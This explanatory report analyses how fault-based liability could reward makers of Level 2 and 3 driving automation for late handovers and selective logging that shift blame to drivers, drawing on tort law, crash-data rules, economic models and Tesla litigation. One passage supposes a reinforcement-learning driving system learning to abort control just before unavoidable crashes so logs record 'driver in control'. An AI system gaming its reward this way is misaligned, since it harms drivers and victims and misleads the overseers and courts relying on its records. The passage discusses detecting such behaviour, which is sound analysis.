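# How liability rules could reward AI systems for manipulating who appears at fault

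## What does it mean to manipulate who appears at fault?

Liability rules determine who pays when an accident causes harm. In most road accidents, liability depends on fault, so the careless party pays. This gives people a reason to be careful, but also a reason to look careful, because judges and jurors don't see the accident itself and must rely on testimony, photographs and, increasingly, data from the vehicles. A company that writes software to do part of the driving, and also designs the log of what the software did, influences both what happens in an accident and the evidence of it.

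In one hypothetical case, an automated system is steering a car and controlling its speed at 100 km/h while a human driver supervises. The system doesn't brake for a stationary vehicle in the lane ahead or warn the driver. It gives up control one second before the car hits the vehicle and injures the person inside. The log entry for the moment of impact is "driver in control".

The entry is true, but it is little evidence of who was at fault, because the driver could not have stopped in time. When the driver receives control, the obstacle is about 28 metres away. A driver who immediately braked as hard as a dry road allows (about 8 metres per second squared) would still hit it at roughly 65 km/h. With half a second to react, the impact speed would be about 84 km/h. The example is invented but plausible, since US investigators found that in a group of crashes, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control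 less than a second before impact on average. The example does not establish why the system gave up control, and the right response depends heavily on the reason.

### Who is driving

The usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). SAE International, an engineers' association, defines it in the standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The car in the example is at Level 2, so it steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise constantly, which includes noticing the stopped vehicle. At Level 3, the human may stop supervising but must respond to a takeover request, which is the automation's signal to resume control. The September 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy* describes Level 3 more plainly, with human driving "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

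A Level 3 system must issue its takeover request early enough for the human to respond. However, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system does not have to warn of anything. The supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted.

Under the SAE International standard, the manufacturer sets a car's automation level by deciding what role the human should have, so observers can't determine the level from the car's behaviour. Koopman remarks that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. The standard also treats these roles as technical, not legal, and a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. "Driver" therefore describes a person's assigned role, and problems arise when a juror sees the word in a log and takes it as a finding of fault.

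A handover is any transfer of control from the automation to the human, whoever starts it. The automation may issue a takeover request and wait. The human may override the automation, suspending or cancelling it by steering, braking or accelerating. Or the automation may abort, ending its own control of the vehicle. A log that records only the outcome cannot distinguish between these. If the driver in the example had looked up at the last moment and braked, that would have been an override, but the entry would still have read "driver in control".

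An abort can be appropriate, because a car that can no longer interpret the road should not keep steering as if it could. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems and does not bind the United States, requires something similar. A system that detects that it has passed its limits must go into stand-by and notify the driver at once. It must also end its assistance in a controllable way that allows for the driver's reaction time, and give notice with suitable lead time when it detects that it is approaching a limit. The problem with the abort in the example is that it hands over control too late for the human to avoid the crash.

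How much time is enough depends on the human. Koopman puts the best-case time between perceiving a problem and starting to respond at a fraction of a second, but responding can take tens of seconds if the situation is complex or the supervisor's mind has wandered. Few drivers will have a foot ready at the thousandth stop sign after the car has stopped correctly at the first 999. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, is meant to cover this case at Level 3. If the driver does not answer the takeover request, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" itself rather than leave the task to an unresponsive human.

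### Who pays

The injured person can sue the driver, the manufacturer or both. The claim against the driver is normally negligence, which means that the driver failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and that this failure caused the harm. The claim against the manufacturer is normally product liability, which requires a defect in the product. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) describes the kinds of defect that US courts recognise. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own specifications, for example because a bolt is loose or, perhaps, because a programmer typed a speed limit as 255 instead of 25. It has a design defect if a cost-effective change to the design could have avoided a foreseeable injury, and a warning defect if its instructions are inadequate.

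Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm however careful it was. Lawyers often describe product liability as strict, a description that Robertson explains fits manufacturing defects best. Courts judge designs and warnings by reasonableness or by weighing costs against benefits, which is close to judging fault. In the running example, the injured person would most naturally claim a design defect, arguing that an affordable alternative, such as an earlier alert or a system that braked until impact, would have prevented the injury or made it less severe. The log would matter even under a fully strict rule, because a manufacturer that had to pay for every crash under automation would care a great deal whether the log recorded "driver in control".

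Comparative fault links the two claims, because the court or jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, called a fault share, and divides the damages accordingly. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 60% to the driver and 40% to the manufacturer. In the simplest version of the rule, the manufacturer pays $400,000. If the jury instead assigns the driver 90% because of the log entry, the manufacturer pays $100,000 for the same crash and injuries. When the injured person is the driver, the driver's own share reduces the award, and in many states a share above half eliminates it.

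State law governs most of this, and states disagree on whether comparative fault applies to strict product liability. Ohio's supreme court has refused to apply it, while Vermont's has treated the two as compatible. Lawyers and courts also have far more experience with claims against drivers than with claims against car manufacturers. Robertson cites 5,000 to 12,000 resolved negligence claims against drivers in each year since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 resolved product liability cases against manufacturers.

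The claimant in a civil case usually bears the burden of showing that the claim is more likely true than not, so a missing fact hurts the side that needed it. Software makes this worse because its faults may leave no trace. Some states ease the problem with the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. Other states, including Texas according to Robertson, generally require the claimant to identify the specific failure. In those states, the manufacturer can win because its log, though accurate, leaves out details the claimant needs.

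### What the crash record consists of

The crash record is all the data people use to reconstruct who did what before an accident. Different parties hold different parts of it.

A car's event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, states in its rule *Event Data Recorders* (2026) that the recorder's purpose is to help investigators understand things like speed, braking and throttle position just before a crash severe enough to trigger it. The older requirement is five seconds of data at two samples a second, which in the running example gives two or three readings after the abort. An NHTSA study found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or off the road, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The 2026 rule delays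 that change, so large manufacturers must comply in a quarter of their recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and in all of them only from September 2031. Recorders remain voluntary, though a safety group commenting on the rule said over 99% of vehicles have one.

Most of these data legally belong to the car's owner or lessee, because the US *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* gives them ownership of whatever an event data recorder retains. Third parties need consent or a court order to retrieve the data, according to the law firm Hirst Applegate's summary of the act. *Senate Report 114-147* also mentions investigations and traffic-safety research among the purposes for which others may retrieve them. In California, a manufacturer must disclose in the owner's manual that a new car has such a recorder, according to the state law's text on FindLaw. But speed, brake and throttle traces mainly show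 what the car did, and don't by themselves show who or what was controlling it.

Investigators usually need telemetry for that, the data that a connected car sends to its manufacturer's servers. Telemetry can include the state of the automation, the alerts and the driver's inputs over a much longer period. The manufacturer normally holds it. The ownership clause of the 2015 act covers data in an event data recorder and does not mention telemetry. An injured person has to ask the company for it and, if the company refuses, ask a court. Level 3 cars under the UN lane-keeping regulation also carry a separate data store, which exists solely so that people can determine how the system and the driver interacted.

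A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is paying attention, for example by tracking the eyes or measuring force on the steering wheel. Its data may stay in the car or go to the manufacturer, and either way an outsider often needs the manufacturer's help to read them. Footage of a driver looking at a phone is evidence against the driver, but Koopman would have investigators also ask whether the system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. If the system registered ten seconds of inattention and the car carried on at full speed, the same footage counts against the design.

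Video is the most scattered part of the evidence. The car's own cameras may save clips locally, where the owner can access them, or upload them to the manufacturer. Other drivers' dashcams and roadside cameras belong to people with no stake in the result. That makes their recordings valuable, but it also means that whether the recordings survive depends on luck.

### How a party can shape the record

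Manipulating who appears at fault means changing the evidence about who was responsible without making the accident less likely or less severe. It can happen at three points.

One way to manipulate who appears at fault is to change the events before the crash. The abort in the running example changes the facts, and the log then records them accurately. A takeover request half a second before impact works in the same way, since it puts "driver warned" into the record while giving the driver almost no chance to act. Rules against tampering with evidence do not cover this, because no one has falsified anything. The late handover also makes the crash worse if the automation would otherwise have braked through the last second. If the automation had no useful action left, the handover does not reduce safety but may still help in court.

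How the car records control can also affect who appears at fault. If its software stores who was in control at impact but not when control last changed, the log won't show the abort, and a reader would assume that the driver had been driving all along. Coarse sampling, a buffer that overwrites itself, or a single label for aborts and overrides can have the same effect.

The last point at which a company can manipulate who appears at fault is disclosure. It can hold the full history on a server but release the final entry without the minute before it, or publish safety statistics that count only crashes with the automation on at impact. Which crashes count also depends on how "on" is defined. Under UNECE's Level 2 regulation, an injury crash is a "safety-critical occurrence" if the system was in "on" mode at the time, and "on" includes stand-by. A crash would therefore still count if the system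 had aborted into stand-by one second earlier, but not if it had failed completely and switched to "off".

Selective logging means recording, keeping or disclosing some facts about an accident and not others, in a way that changes who appears at fault. The definition leaves out motive because the effect on the record is the same whatever the motive.

### Where the behaviour can come from

A company may deliberately manipulate who appears at fault. Someone sets the abort threshold, trims the log or withholds the file because doing so will shift blame to the driver. The law has strong tools for this, including punitive damages, fraud claims and court sanctions for destroying evidence. All of them require proof of what people knew and wanted, which is found more in emails, design documents and testimony than in the car.

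Engineers can produce the same late handover without meaning to shift blame. They may have followed the sensible principle that a system should stop steering once it passes its limits, but in a car that recognises a stopped vehicle far too late. They may have kept the log short to save memory. An inquiry into intent would clear them, and the design would continue to shift blame. A design-defect claim suits this case better because it requires showing that a feasible improvement existed, without having to prove intent. A technical rule that specifies what the car must log, or how regulators count a crash that follows an abort, also suits it better.

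A system may also have learned the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score. Suppose the score falls steeply for a crash under automation and hardly at all for a handover. Once a crash is unavoidable, handing over then scores better than keeping control, and training can strengthen the habit even though no engineer wrote it or knows of it. The running example is not evidence that this has happened, because an ordinary hand-written rule would produce the same log. If it did happen, searching the company's emails would not reveal it. Engineers would have to change the score so that a handover no longer affects it, then test whether the system behaves differently near a crash. Such software controls the steering, the brakes and perhaps the alerts, but normally not the format of the log or the company's replies to a court,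 so learned blame-shifting would most likely consist of late handovers.

An accidental or learned late handover can become deliberate if the company discovers that it helps in court and leaves it alone for that reason. From then on, the remedies for deliberate conduct apply. The crash log will not show when the company made that choice, though internal test reports might.

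## When does it pay a company more to look blameless than to be safe?

When a court divides damages by fault, a company's expected bill for crashes is the product of three numbers:

expected liability = crash probability × harm per crash × fault share

A 10% cut in the crash probability, the harm per crash or the company's share of the fault cuts its expected liability bill by 10%. Better sensors reduce the crash probability, and earlier braking also reduces the harm, so both reduce injuries. Lowering the fault share alone prevents no injuries and only moves part of the bill to the driver, or leaves it with the injured person if the driver can't pay. A company that cares only about its bill will buy whichever reduction is cheapest, and lowering its fault share by changing when the automation aborts may cost far less than a better sensor.

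### A worked example

In an invented example, a crash causes $10 million of harm, each car has a 0.0010 chance of crashing in a year, and juries assign the manufacturer 60% of the fault. The manufacturer then changes the software so that the automation aborts just before an impact instead of braking until the end. Some crashes that the final braking would have prevented now happen, so each car's yearly chance of crashing rises to 0.0012. But the log now shows "driver in control", and the manufacturer's share of the fault falls to 20%.

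| Per car and year | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Manufacturer's fault share | 60% | 20% |
| Manufacturer's expected liability | $6,000 | $2,400 |
| Left to drivers and victims | $4,000 | $9,600 |

The manufacturer saves $3,600 per car while expected harm rises by $2,000, so drivers and victims are $5,600 worse off. To save as much through safety, the manufacturer would have to cut the crash probability by 60%, to 0.0004.

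The size of the harm does not affect whether the change pays. If the crash probability goes from p₀ to p₁ and the fault share from s₀ to s₁, the manufacturer gains whenever

p₁ × s₁ < p₀ × s₀, which is the same as p₁ / p₀ < s₀ / s₁

Here the crash probability rises by a factor of 1.2 and the fault share falls by a factor of 3. The new design could make crashes almost three times as likely as before and still save the manufacturer money.

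A lower fault share also weakens the financial case for later safety improvements. Suppose a brake upgrade costs $400 per car a year and lowers the crash probability by 0.0001, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm. The upgrade is worth buying if the manufacturer's fault share is 60%, because it saves the company $600, but not if the share is 20%, because it then saves only $200.

Strict liability for the whole harm would reverse the result. The manufacturer would pay $10,000 per car under the old design and $12,000 under the new one, so the change would cost it $2,000 per car, the same as the extra harm. But US courts mostly do not judge designs this strictly.

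The reward for shifting blame can be even larger when the injured person is the driver. In most states, claimants recover nothing if their share of the fault is above about 50%, according to *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019). The driver's share under the new design is 80%, so the manufacturer would pay an injured driver nothing in those states. Small changes to the crash record matter most near the cut-off, where raising the driver's share from 49% to 51% reduces the payment from $5.1 million to nothing. Evidence against the driver helps a manufacturer less in states that don't apply comparative fault to product claims, such as Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, though it may still persuade a jury that the driver, rather than a defect, caused the crash.

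### The chance of being found out

So far the calculation assumes that nobody discovers what the new design does to the record. Let q be the probability, for each crash, that the claimant proves it, and suppose that the manufacturer then pays the full harm. Its expected liability per car becomes

$12,000 × [(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × 1] = $2,400 + $9,600q

The old design costs $6,000, so the change stops paying when q exceeds 3,600 / 9,600, or 37.5%.

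Now add punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant, of four times the harm. A manufacturer that loses on this point pays five times the harm in total:

$12,000 × [(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × 5] = $2,400 + $57,600q

The threshold falls to 3,600 / 57,600, or 6.25%. Manipulation is then unprofitable if claimants can prove it in one case out of 15.

Whether courts could award that much depends on the state. According to Talley, the US Supreme Court treats punitive awards as constitutionally suspect when they are about ten times the compensation, which leaves room for a multiple of four. But Texas caps them at twice the economic loss plus a limited sum for other harm. If all $10 million were economic loss, the threshold in Texas would be about 10.7%. Some states exclude injury or death claims from punitive damages, which brings the threshold back to 37.5%. Punitive damages also require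 proof of especially bad conduct, so an unintended late handover would probably not lead to them.

The value of q is hard to estimate because successful concealment leaves little trace. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) examined the surveys behind many lawyers' and judges' belief that litigants tamper with evidence all the time, and found those surveys unreliable. The belief may still be right, but it does not show how often companies succeed in concealing evidence.

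### Models in which the court sees what happened

Economists have worked out in some detail how to divide liability between manufacturers and other road users, but they usually assume that nobody can distort the evidence.

Talley starts from the standard economic model of accidents. An injurer and a victim each choose how much to spend on care, and more care by either makes a crash less likely. If injurers never pay, they have no reason to take care, and if they always pay, victims have no reason to. A negligence rule can give both the right incentive if courts set the required care at the point where another dollar of care would prevent just a dollar of harm. The injurer meets the standard to avoid liability, and the victim takes care too because the remaining losses fall on the victim.

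Talley then replaces some of the human injurers with fully automated cars. The designer pays to widen the range of situations that the car can handle. The car avoids every accident inside that range and does nothing useful outside it. It makes little sense to ask whether such software was careful at the moment of the crash, so courts have to judge the design. Talley finds that either a negligence rule for the design or strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness can still lead everyone to take the right amount of care. Damages may have to exceed the harm, because a designer who pays only for injuries ignores the effort that a better car would save other people.

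These results require courts to be able to verify afterwards how careful everyone was. Under a negligence rule, a company that just meets the standard of care pays nothing, while one that just misses it pays for the whole harm. If courts can see only how careful a company looks, this difference gives it a strong reason to look careful. Talley varies what the victim knows about the car before the crash, but not what the court can learn later. The working paper, an unfinished draft, also leaves cars with human monitors for future work, so it doesn't model handovers between the car and a human.

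Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, write the fault share as a formula. A lawmaker sets standards of care, a manufacturer chooses how good its sensors are, and human drivers choose how attentive to be. When an automated car and a human driver crash, the manufacturer's fault share is

(σ_A / c_A) / (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H)

where c_A and c_H are the care taken by the automated car and the human, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards the lawmaker sets for them. With equal standards and equal care, each side bears half. If the manufacturer doubles the car's care, its share falls to a third and crashes also become rarer.

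In this model, the manufacturer can lower its share of fault only by making a safer car, so the conflict in the worked example can't arise. It would arise if c_A stood for the care shown in the crash record, because the manufacturer could then cut its share from a half to a third by changing only the log. Di and colleagues are more concerned with human drivers, who may become careless as the roads seem safer to them. They consider only Level 5 cars because modelling Levels 2 and 3 would require understanding better how people interact with the automation.

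*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models an AI system whose user must sometimes step in. The manufacturer chooses the price and how much the system can do without help. The more the system can do, the less attentive users become, and the more harm they cause when they have to intervene. Only some users know this about themselves.

In their numerical example, a highly autonomous system has a total expected cost to society of 39, compared with 41 for a less autonomous one. A manufacturer that sells cheaply to everyone and pays for no accidents prefers the less autonomous system, because it earns 11 from that system and 7 from the other. If the manufacturer must pay for all the harm, it earns 1 from the highly autonomous system and loses 1 on the less autonomous one. But under full liability it can earn more, 2, by raising the price until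 only the self-aware users buy, which keeps the highly autonomous system away from everyone else.

In this model, lawmakers fix the liability shares in advance, so evidence plays no part. The car's price still affects whether blame-shifting is profitable, because buyers who expect to pay for crashes will pay less for the car. In the worked example, the new design moves $5,600 a year onto drivers and victims. If all of it fell on drivers and every buyer knew this, buyers would want $5,600 a year off the price. The manufacturer, having saved $3,600 in liability, would end up $2,000 worse off, just as under strict liability. Even partial awareness could be enough, because the change stops being profitable once the price reflects about 64% of the shifted cost.

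However, car buyers are unlikely to know when the automation will abort or how the log will describe it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses a similar problem for professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use generative AI. Users can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer has a reason to invest only if it is liable for errors. Making the user liable is worthwhile only if it gets the user to check the AI's output. The paper also discusses a rule that lets users escape liability if they supervised the AI, and how much such a rule can require courts to verify. In a car, much of the evidence of supervision would come from the driver monitoring system, which the manufacturer designs or chooses.

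### When companies can shape the evidence

Research on concealment does not assume that the court will see the evidence. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that a penalty discourages a violation but also gives anyone who still commits it more reason to hide it. If the fine is $100,000, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the violator, and doubling the fine doubles that value.

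Punitive damages have both effects in the worked example. Each percentage point off q saves the manufacturer $96 per car a year without them and $576 with them. With punitive damages and a q of 10%, the new design has an expected liability of $8,160, well above the old design's $6,000. But if the manufacturer can halve q, perhaps by storing less data, the new design's expected liability falls to $5,280 and switching to it pays again. The 6.25% threshold is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the manufacturer has some control over q.

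Courts can punish concealment too, but a penalty for deleting a log also gives a company a reason to hide the deletion. Sanchirico argues that penalties alone would work only if each further layer of concealment carried a heavier penalty than the one before, and courts can hardly tell the layers apart. Some common remedies are lighter. For example, when a company fails to produce a document, a judge may tell the jury that it can infer the document was damaging. That instruction makes the company more likely to lose, but it might also have lost if it had handed over a damaging document.

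Sanchirico would keep the penalties but put more effort into making concealment less effective. One method is to give employees a reason to keep their own copies of documents, which they can later trade for leniency. Making sure that someone besides the manufacturer also has a copy of the crash log would apply the same idea to cars.

Some concealment is also legal. A company that destroys documents to obstruct a particular investigation risks prosecution, but one that destroys them under a routine policy, with no particular case in mind, usually does not. Calling the destruction a policy does not always protect the company. In a case discussed in *Record Retention and Preservation Measures*, a court inferred that a company had deliberately destroyed documents while preparing to sue, and refused to accept the name "document retention program" as an excuse.

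Companies can also avoid creating evidence. Sanchirico cites the railway company Union Pacific, which faced lawsuits over accidents at train crossings and told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". The equivalent in a car would be software that never stores the time of an abort.

These practices have drawbacks that limit their use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, laid off some of the staff who handled its shredding. By June 2001 its Enron accountants were surrounded by paper that, under the firm's policy, they should have destroyed long before. But a car's memory can overwrite itself at almost no cost, without an employee having to remember to do it. A car manufacturer is probably limited more by its engineers' need for detailed data to improve the automation.

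A company can also conceal a problem instead of preventing it. According to the US government, when Andersen learned of a government inquiry, it told its Enron team to make the document policy a priority, despite growing time pressure over Enron's accounting problems. Sanchirico treats this as a choice between fixing a problem and covering it up. A late handover can involve the same choice within seconds, if the car could have braked in the time after the abort.

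In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico argues that destroying any one record in advance has little expected value for the maker of a dangerous product, because the maker can seldom foresee which records will hurt it in a future lawsuit. He uses this to explain why the law concentrates on tampering close to a trial. The argument is weaker for driving automation, because engineers can predict years ahead that the parties to a lawsuit will ask who was in control at impact, and can design the software with that question in mind.

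Another model by Sanchirico suggests how to judge evidence. The penalty depends on evidence, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Such evidence can discourage carelessness even if it can be faked, as long as it costs careless parties more to produce. The log entry "driver in control" is weak evidence by this test, because a careless manufacturer can produce it as cheaply as a careful one.

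### What holds companies back

A crash can cost a manufacturer sales as well as damages. In one version of their model, Di and colleagues have automated cars lose market share as crash losses rise, reasoning that early in a technology's life, damage to public opinion hurts the manufacturer more than the direct cost of a crash. In the worked example, the new design causes 0.0002 more crashes per car a year. Lost sales alone would cancel the $3,600 saving if each crash cost the manufacturer $18 million in profit, whoever was at fault. But if the public forgives crashes that it blames on drivers, a lower share of fault protects sales too.

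Drivers' insurers have the money, experts and incentive to prove that the automation was at fault, but only for damages up to the policy limit. Suppose the driver has $1 million of cover. The driver's share of the damages is $4 million under the old design and $8 million under the new one, so the insurer pays $1 million either way. Its expected cost per car rises by only $200 a year, from $1,000 to $1,200. Insurers have more reason to contest fault in moderate crashes, where the policy covers the driver's entire share. The manufacturer's own insurer might charge less for the new design, because it would pay less in claims.

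If the driver has no other money, the victim bears the other $7 million in states that don't make defendants jointly and severally liable. In states that do, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant, so the manufacturer would pay $9 million per crash under either design. Its expected liability would rise from $9,000 to $10,800, and it would gain nothing by shifting blame to the driver.

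Repeated litigation also makes concealment harder. If claimants have a 5% chance of proving the manipulation in each case, the new design pays even with punitive damages of four times the harm. But over 20 independent cases, the chance that at least one claimant proves it is about 64%, and later claimants may be able to use the same evidence. A manufacturer can delay exposure by settling strong cases early and confidentially.

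A regulator can seek a recall without dividing the fault, but it must first notice the problem. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the new design would raise crashes from 100 to 120 a year. Such a count typically varies by about ten through chance alone, so one year of data might not show whether the design caused the increase. The regulator would also have to count crashes that follow an abort as crashes involving automation. If a software update fixes the defect cheaply, the recall prevents further savings but lets the company keep what it has already saved.

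An injured person can claim, without proving intent, that the late handover was itself a design defect. If the jury agrees, the handover can raise the manufacturer's share of the fault. The new design in the example pays only while that share averages less than 50%, because 0.0012 × 50% equals 0.0010 × 60%. If juries that accept the claim assign the manufacturer 80% of the fault and other juries assign it 20%, the late handover stops paying once half of all juries accept the claim.

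## Does handing control to a human shift the blame in law and in jurors' minds?

The worked example assumed that a late handover would sharply lower the manufacturer's share of fault. Whether a real handover shifts fault depends on the driver's legal duties before and after it, and on how jurors judge a driver who has just been handed control of a moving car.

### The driver's duty before and after a handover

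A Level 2 driver must watch the road constantly, so a handover creates no new duty. In the running example, the driver can't be negligent for failing to stop in the last second, because nobody could have. Any negligence came earlier, when the driver failed to notice the stationary vehicle while the automation was still steering. The driver would have been equally careless if the automation had stayed on until impact. On this reasoning, an abort at Level 2 should shift almost no fault to the driver. An abort at Level 3 could shift a lot, because the driver is allowed to ignore the road until a takeover request arrives. Some statutes therefore set a transition period after the request.

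*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) is the fullest US court discussion of a Level 2 driver's responsibility. In it, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on which claims could go to trial. In April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

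Tesla argued that McGee was the sole proximate cause of the crash, meaning the only cause that counts in law. He had admitted that he wasn't looking and that he knew it was his job to drive safely. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden the car's control of its speed by pressing the accelerator more than 30 seconds before the crash, and that the display would have shown that the car would no longer brake. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot was still on and that the relevant safety features still worked.

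The court left the dispute about the override to the jury and refused to treat McGee as the only cause. Under Florida law, an injury can have several proximate causes, and a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor, not the main one. A driver's carelessness can therefore reduce the manufacturer's share of fault without eliminating it.

Juries have sometimes gone further in Tesla's favour. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla blameless. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not point to carelessness on their part.

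### What warnings do for the manufacturer

In 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Tesla drove under a truck's trailer in Florida, killing him. He had set the speed to 69 mph, 14 above the limit. Autopilot stayed on until the collision and never braked, and the car detected no input from Banner in the last eight seconds. Although there was no handover, the case shows how much a manufacturer gains by telling drivers to supervise.

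Banner's estate sued for strict liability and negligence, and the trial judge let it add a claim for punitive damages. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In Florida, negligence justifies punitive damages only if it is as serious as the negligence required for manslaughter. The court found that Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The manual warned that the cruise control could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph. Drivers also had to accept a message about Autosteer's limits before first using it, and the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turned it on.

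The appeal court did not decide the ordinary claims for compensation, so the warnings protected Tesla only from punitive damages. That protection is still valuable, because without punitive damages, claimants must prove manipulation far more often to make it unprofitable.

But *Banner* has not ended punitive awards over Autopilot in Florida. The *Benavides* jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group supporting it, argued that the award had no legal basis, partly because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

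Warnings are a weaker defence against ordinary claims. In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told the driver what to do without mentioning the danger of not doing it. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee hadn't read it, which in Florida normally defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate. The court let the claim proceed because an expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, which might explain why McGee never read the warnings.

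The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits the defence further. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Robertson also argues that a warning is ineffective if it comes too late to be useful. A takeover request half a second before impact would be such a warning.

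### When the manufacturer could foresee the inattention

A plaintiff can accept that the driver was inattentive and still argue that the design made inattention likely. The law generally requires manufacturers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the three months McGee had owned his car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and then back into drive. The plaintiffs' experts said that a longer lockout, or software that refused to run Autopilot on unsuitable roads, would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs also pointed out that General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads.

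Tesla answered that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof and that people used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot. A plaintiffs' expert conceded that no specific study showed that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than drivers without such systems. The court still found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the design had made McGee complacent.

Robertson uses the term "deflected liability" for the way manufacturers push responsibility onto drivers. They advertise automation in ways that encourage trust, and drivers who trust it supervise less and react more slowly. After a crash, the manufacturer blames the driver for not paying attention. Jurors may readily agree, because they know from experience what it is like to speed or play with a phone while driving. Robertson worries that they will blame an inattentive driver even when there is little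 evidence that an attentive one could have avoided the crash. If they do, manufacturers have less reason to build systems that anticipate human error.

She still thinks manufacturers are probably wrong to claim that the driver bears all the responsibility under current law. When a driver's trust is misplaced and the driver can't react in time, she expects the manufacturer to face primary liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's fault. She wants courts to judge the human and the automation as one system.

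That approach can also help the manufacturer. Robertson quotes an example in which 90% of drivers supervise well and become 50% safer, while 10% supervise badly and become twice as dangerous. If every driver covers the same distance, crashes fall by 35% overall. She thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that was significantly safer than ordinary driving. But other legal scholars argue that a design can be unreasonably dangerous even if it is less dangerous than what people used before. The 10% might also drive more safely with better monitoring.

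Monitoring has a practical limit. A car that constantly demands the driver's full attention loses much of the benefit of automation, as the legal scholar Joseph Avery points out in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*.

### How long a driver needs to take over

Robertson cites articles from 2019 and 2020 suggesting that people need at least two to three seconds to recognise that a warning requires action. Drivers using Level 1 or Level 2 automation may also take up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving manually. These are reaction times, and Koopman points out that a driver whose mind has wandered may need much longer.

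At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 to 83 metres in two to three seconds. It then needs another 48 metres to stop with the same hard braking as in the running example, so the driver would have to receive control about 3.7 to 4.7 seconds away from the obstacle. An extra 1.5 seconds of delay raises the upper figure to about 6.2 seconds. Steering around the obstacle might take less time, but only if there is somewhere to go. A handover one second before impact is too late by any of these figures.

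How the car communicates also matters. In research Robertson describes, isolated warnings left drivers to work out what was wrong, while continuous information about the automation's limits was more effective. Drivers also reacted faster to combined visual and audible signals.

These measurements only partly help a claimant, because a manufacturer can reply that an attentive Level 2 driver would not have needed to regain awareness. McGee, for example, had about 11 seconds to see the junction. The measurements are more useful for showing that lapses in supervision are predictable, which supports a design-defect claim.

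### Whom people blame after a handover

Avery tested whether people blame the human after a handover. In his first experiment, 30 people eligible for US jury service each read 16 accident reports. In every report, the AI told the driver to take over before the crash. Avery varied how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

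The average was 12.5, about 2.5 standard deviations below the midpoint, a very large effect. The average for each report was below 28. Two further groups of 30 rated the driver against the AI's developers or the company that made it, and the averages were 12.5 and 15.4. Another 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation, with similar results.

But those numbers are weaker evidence about late handovers than they seem. In some reports the driver had been in control for only "moments or minutes", but in others it had been half an hour or more, and blaming the driver may then be reasonable. Every report also included a handover, so the experiment can't show how much blame the handover itself added.

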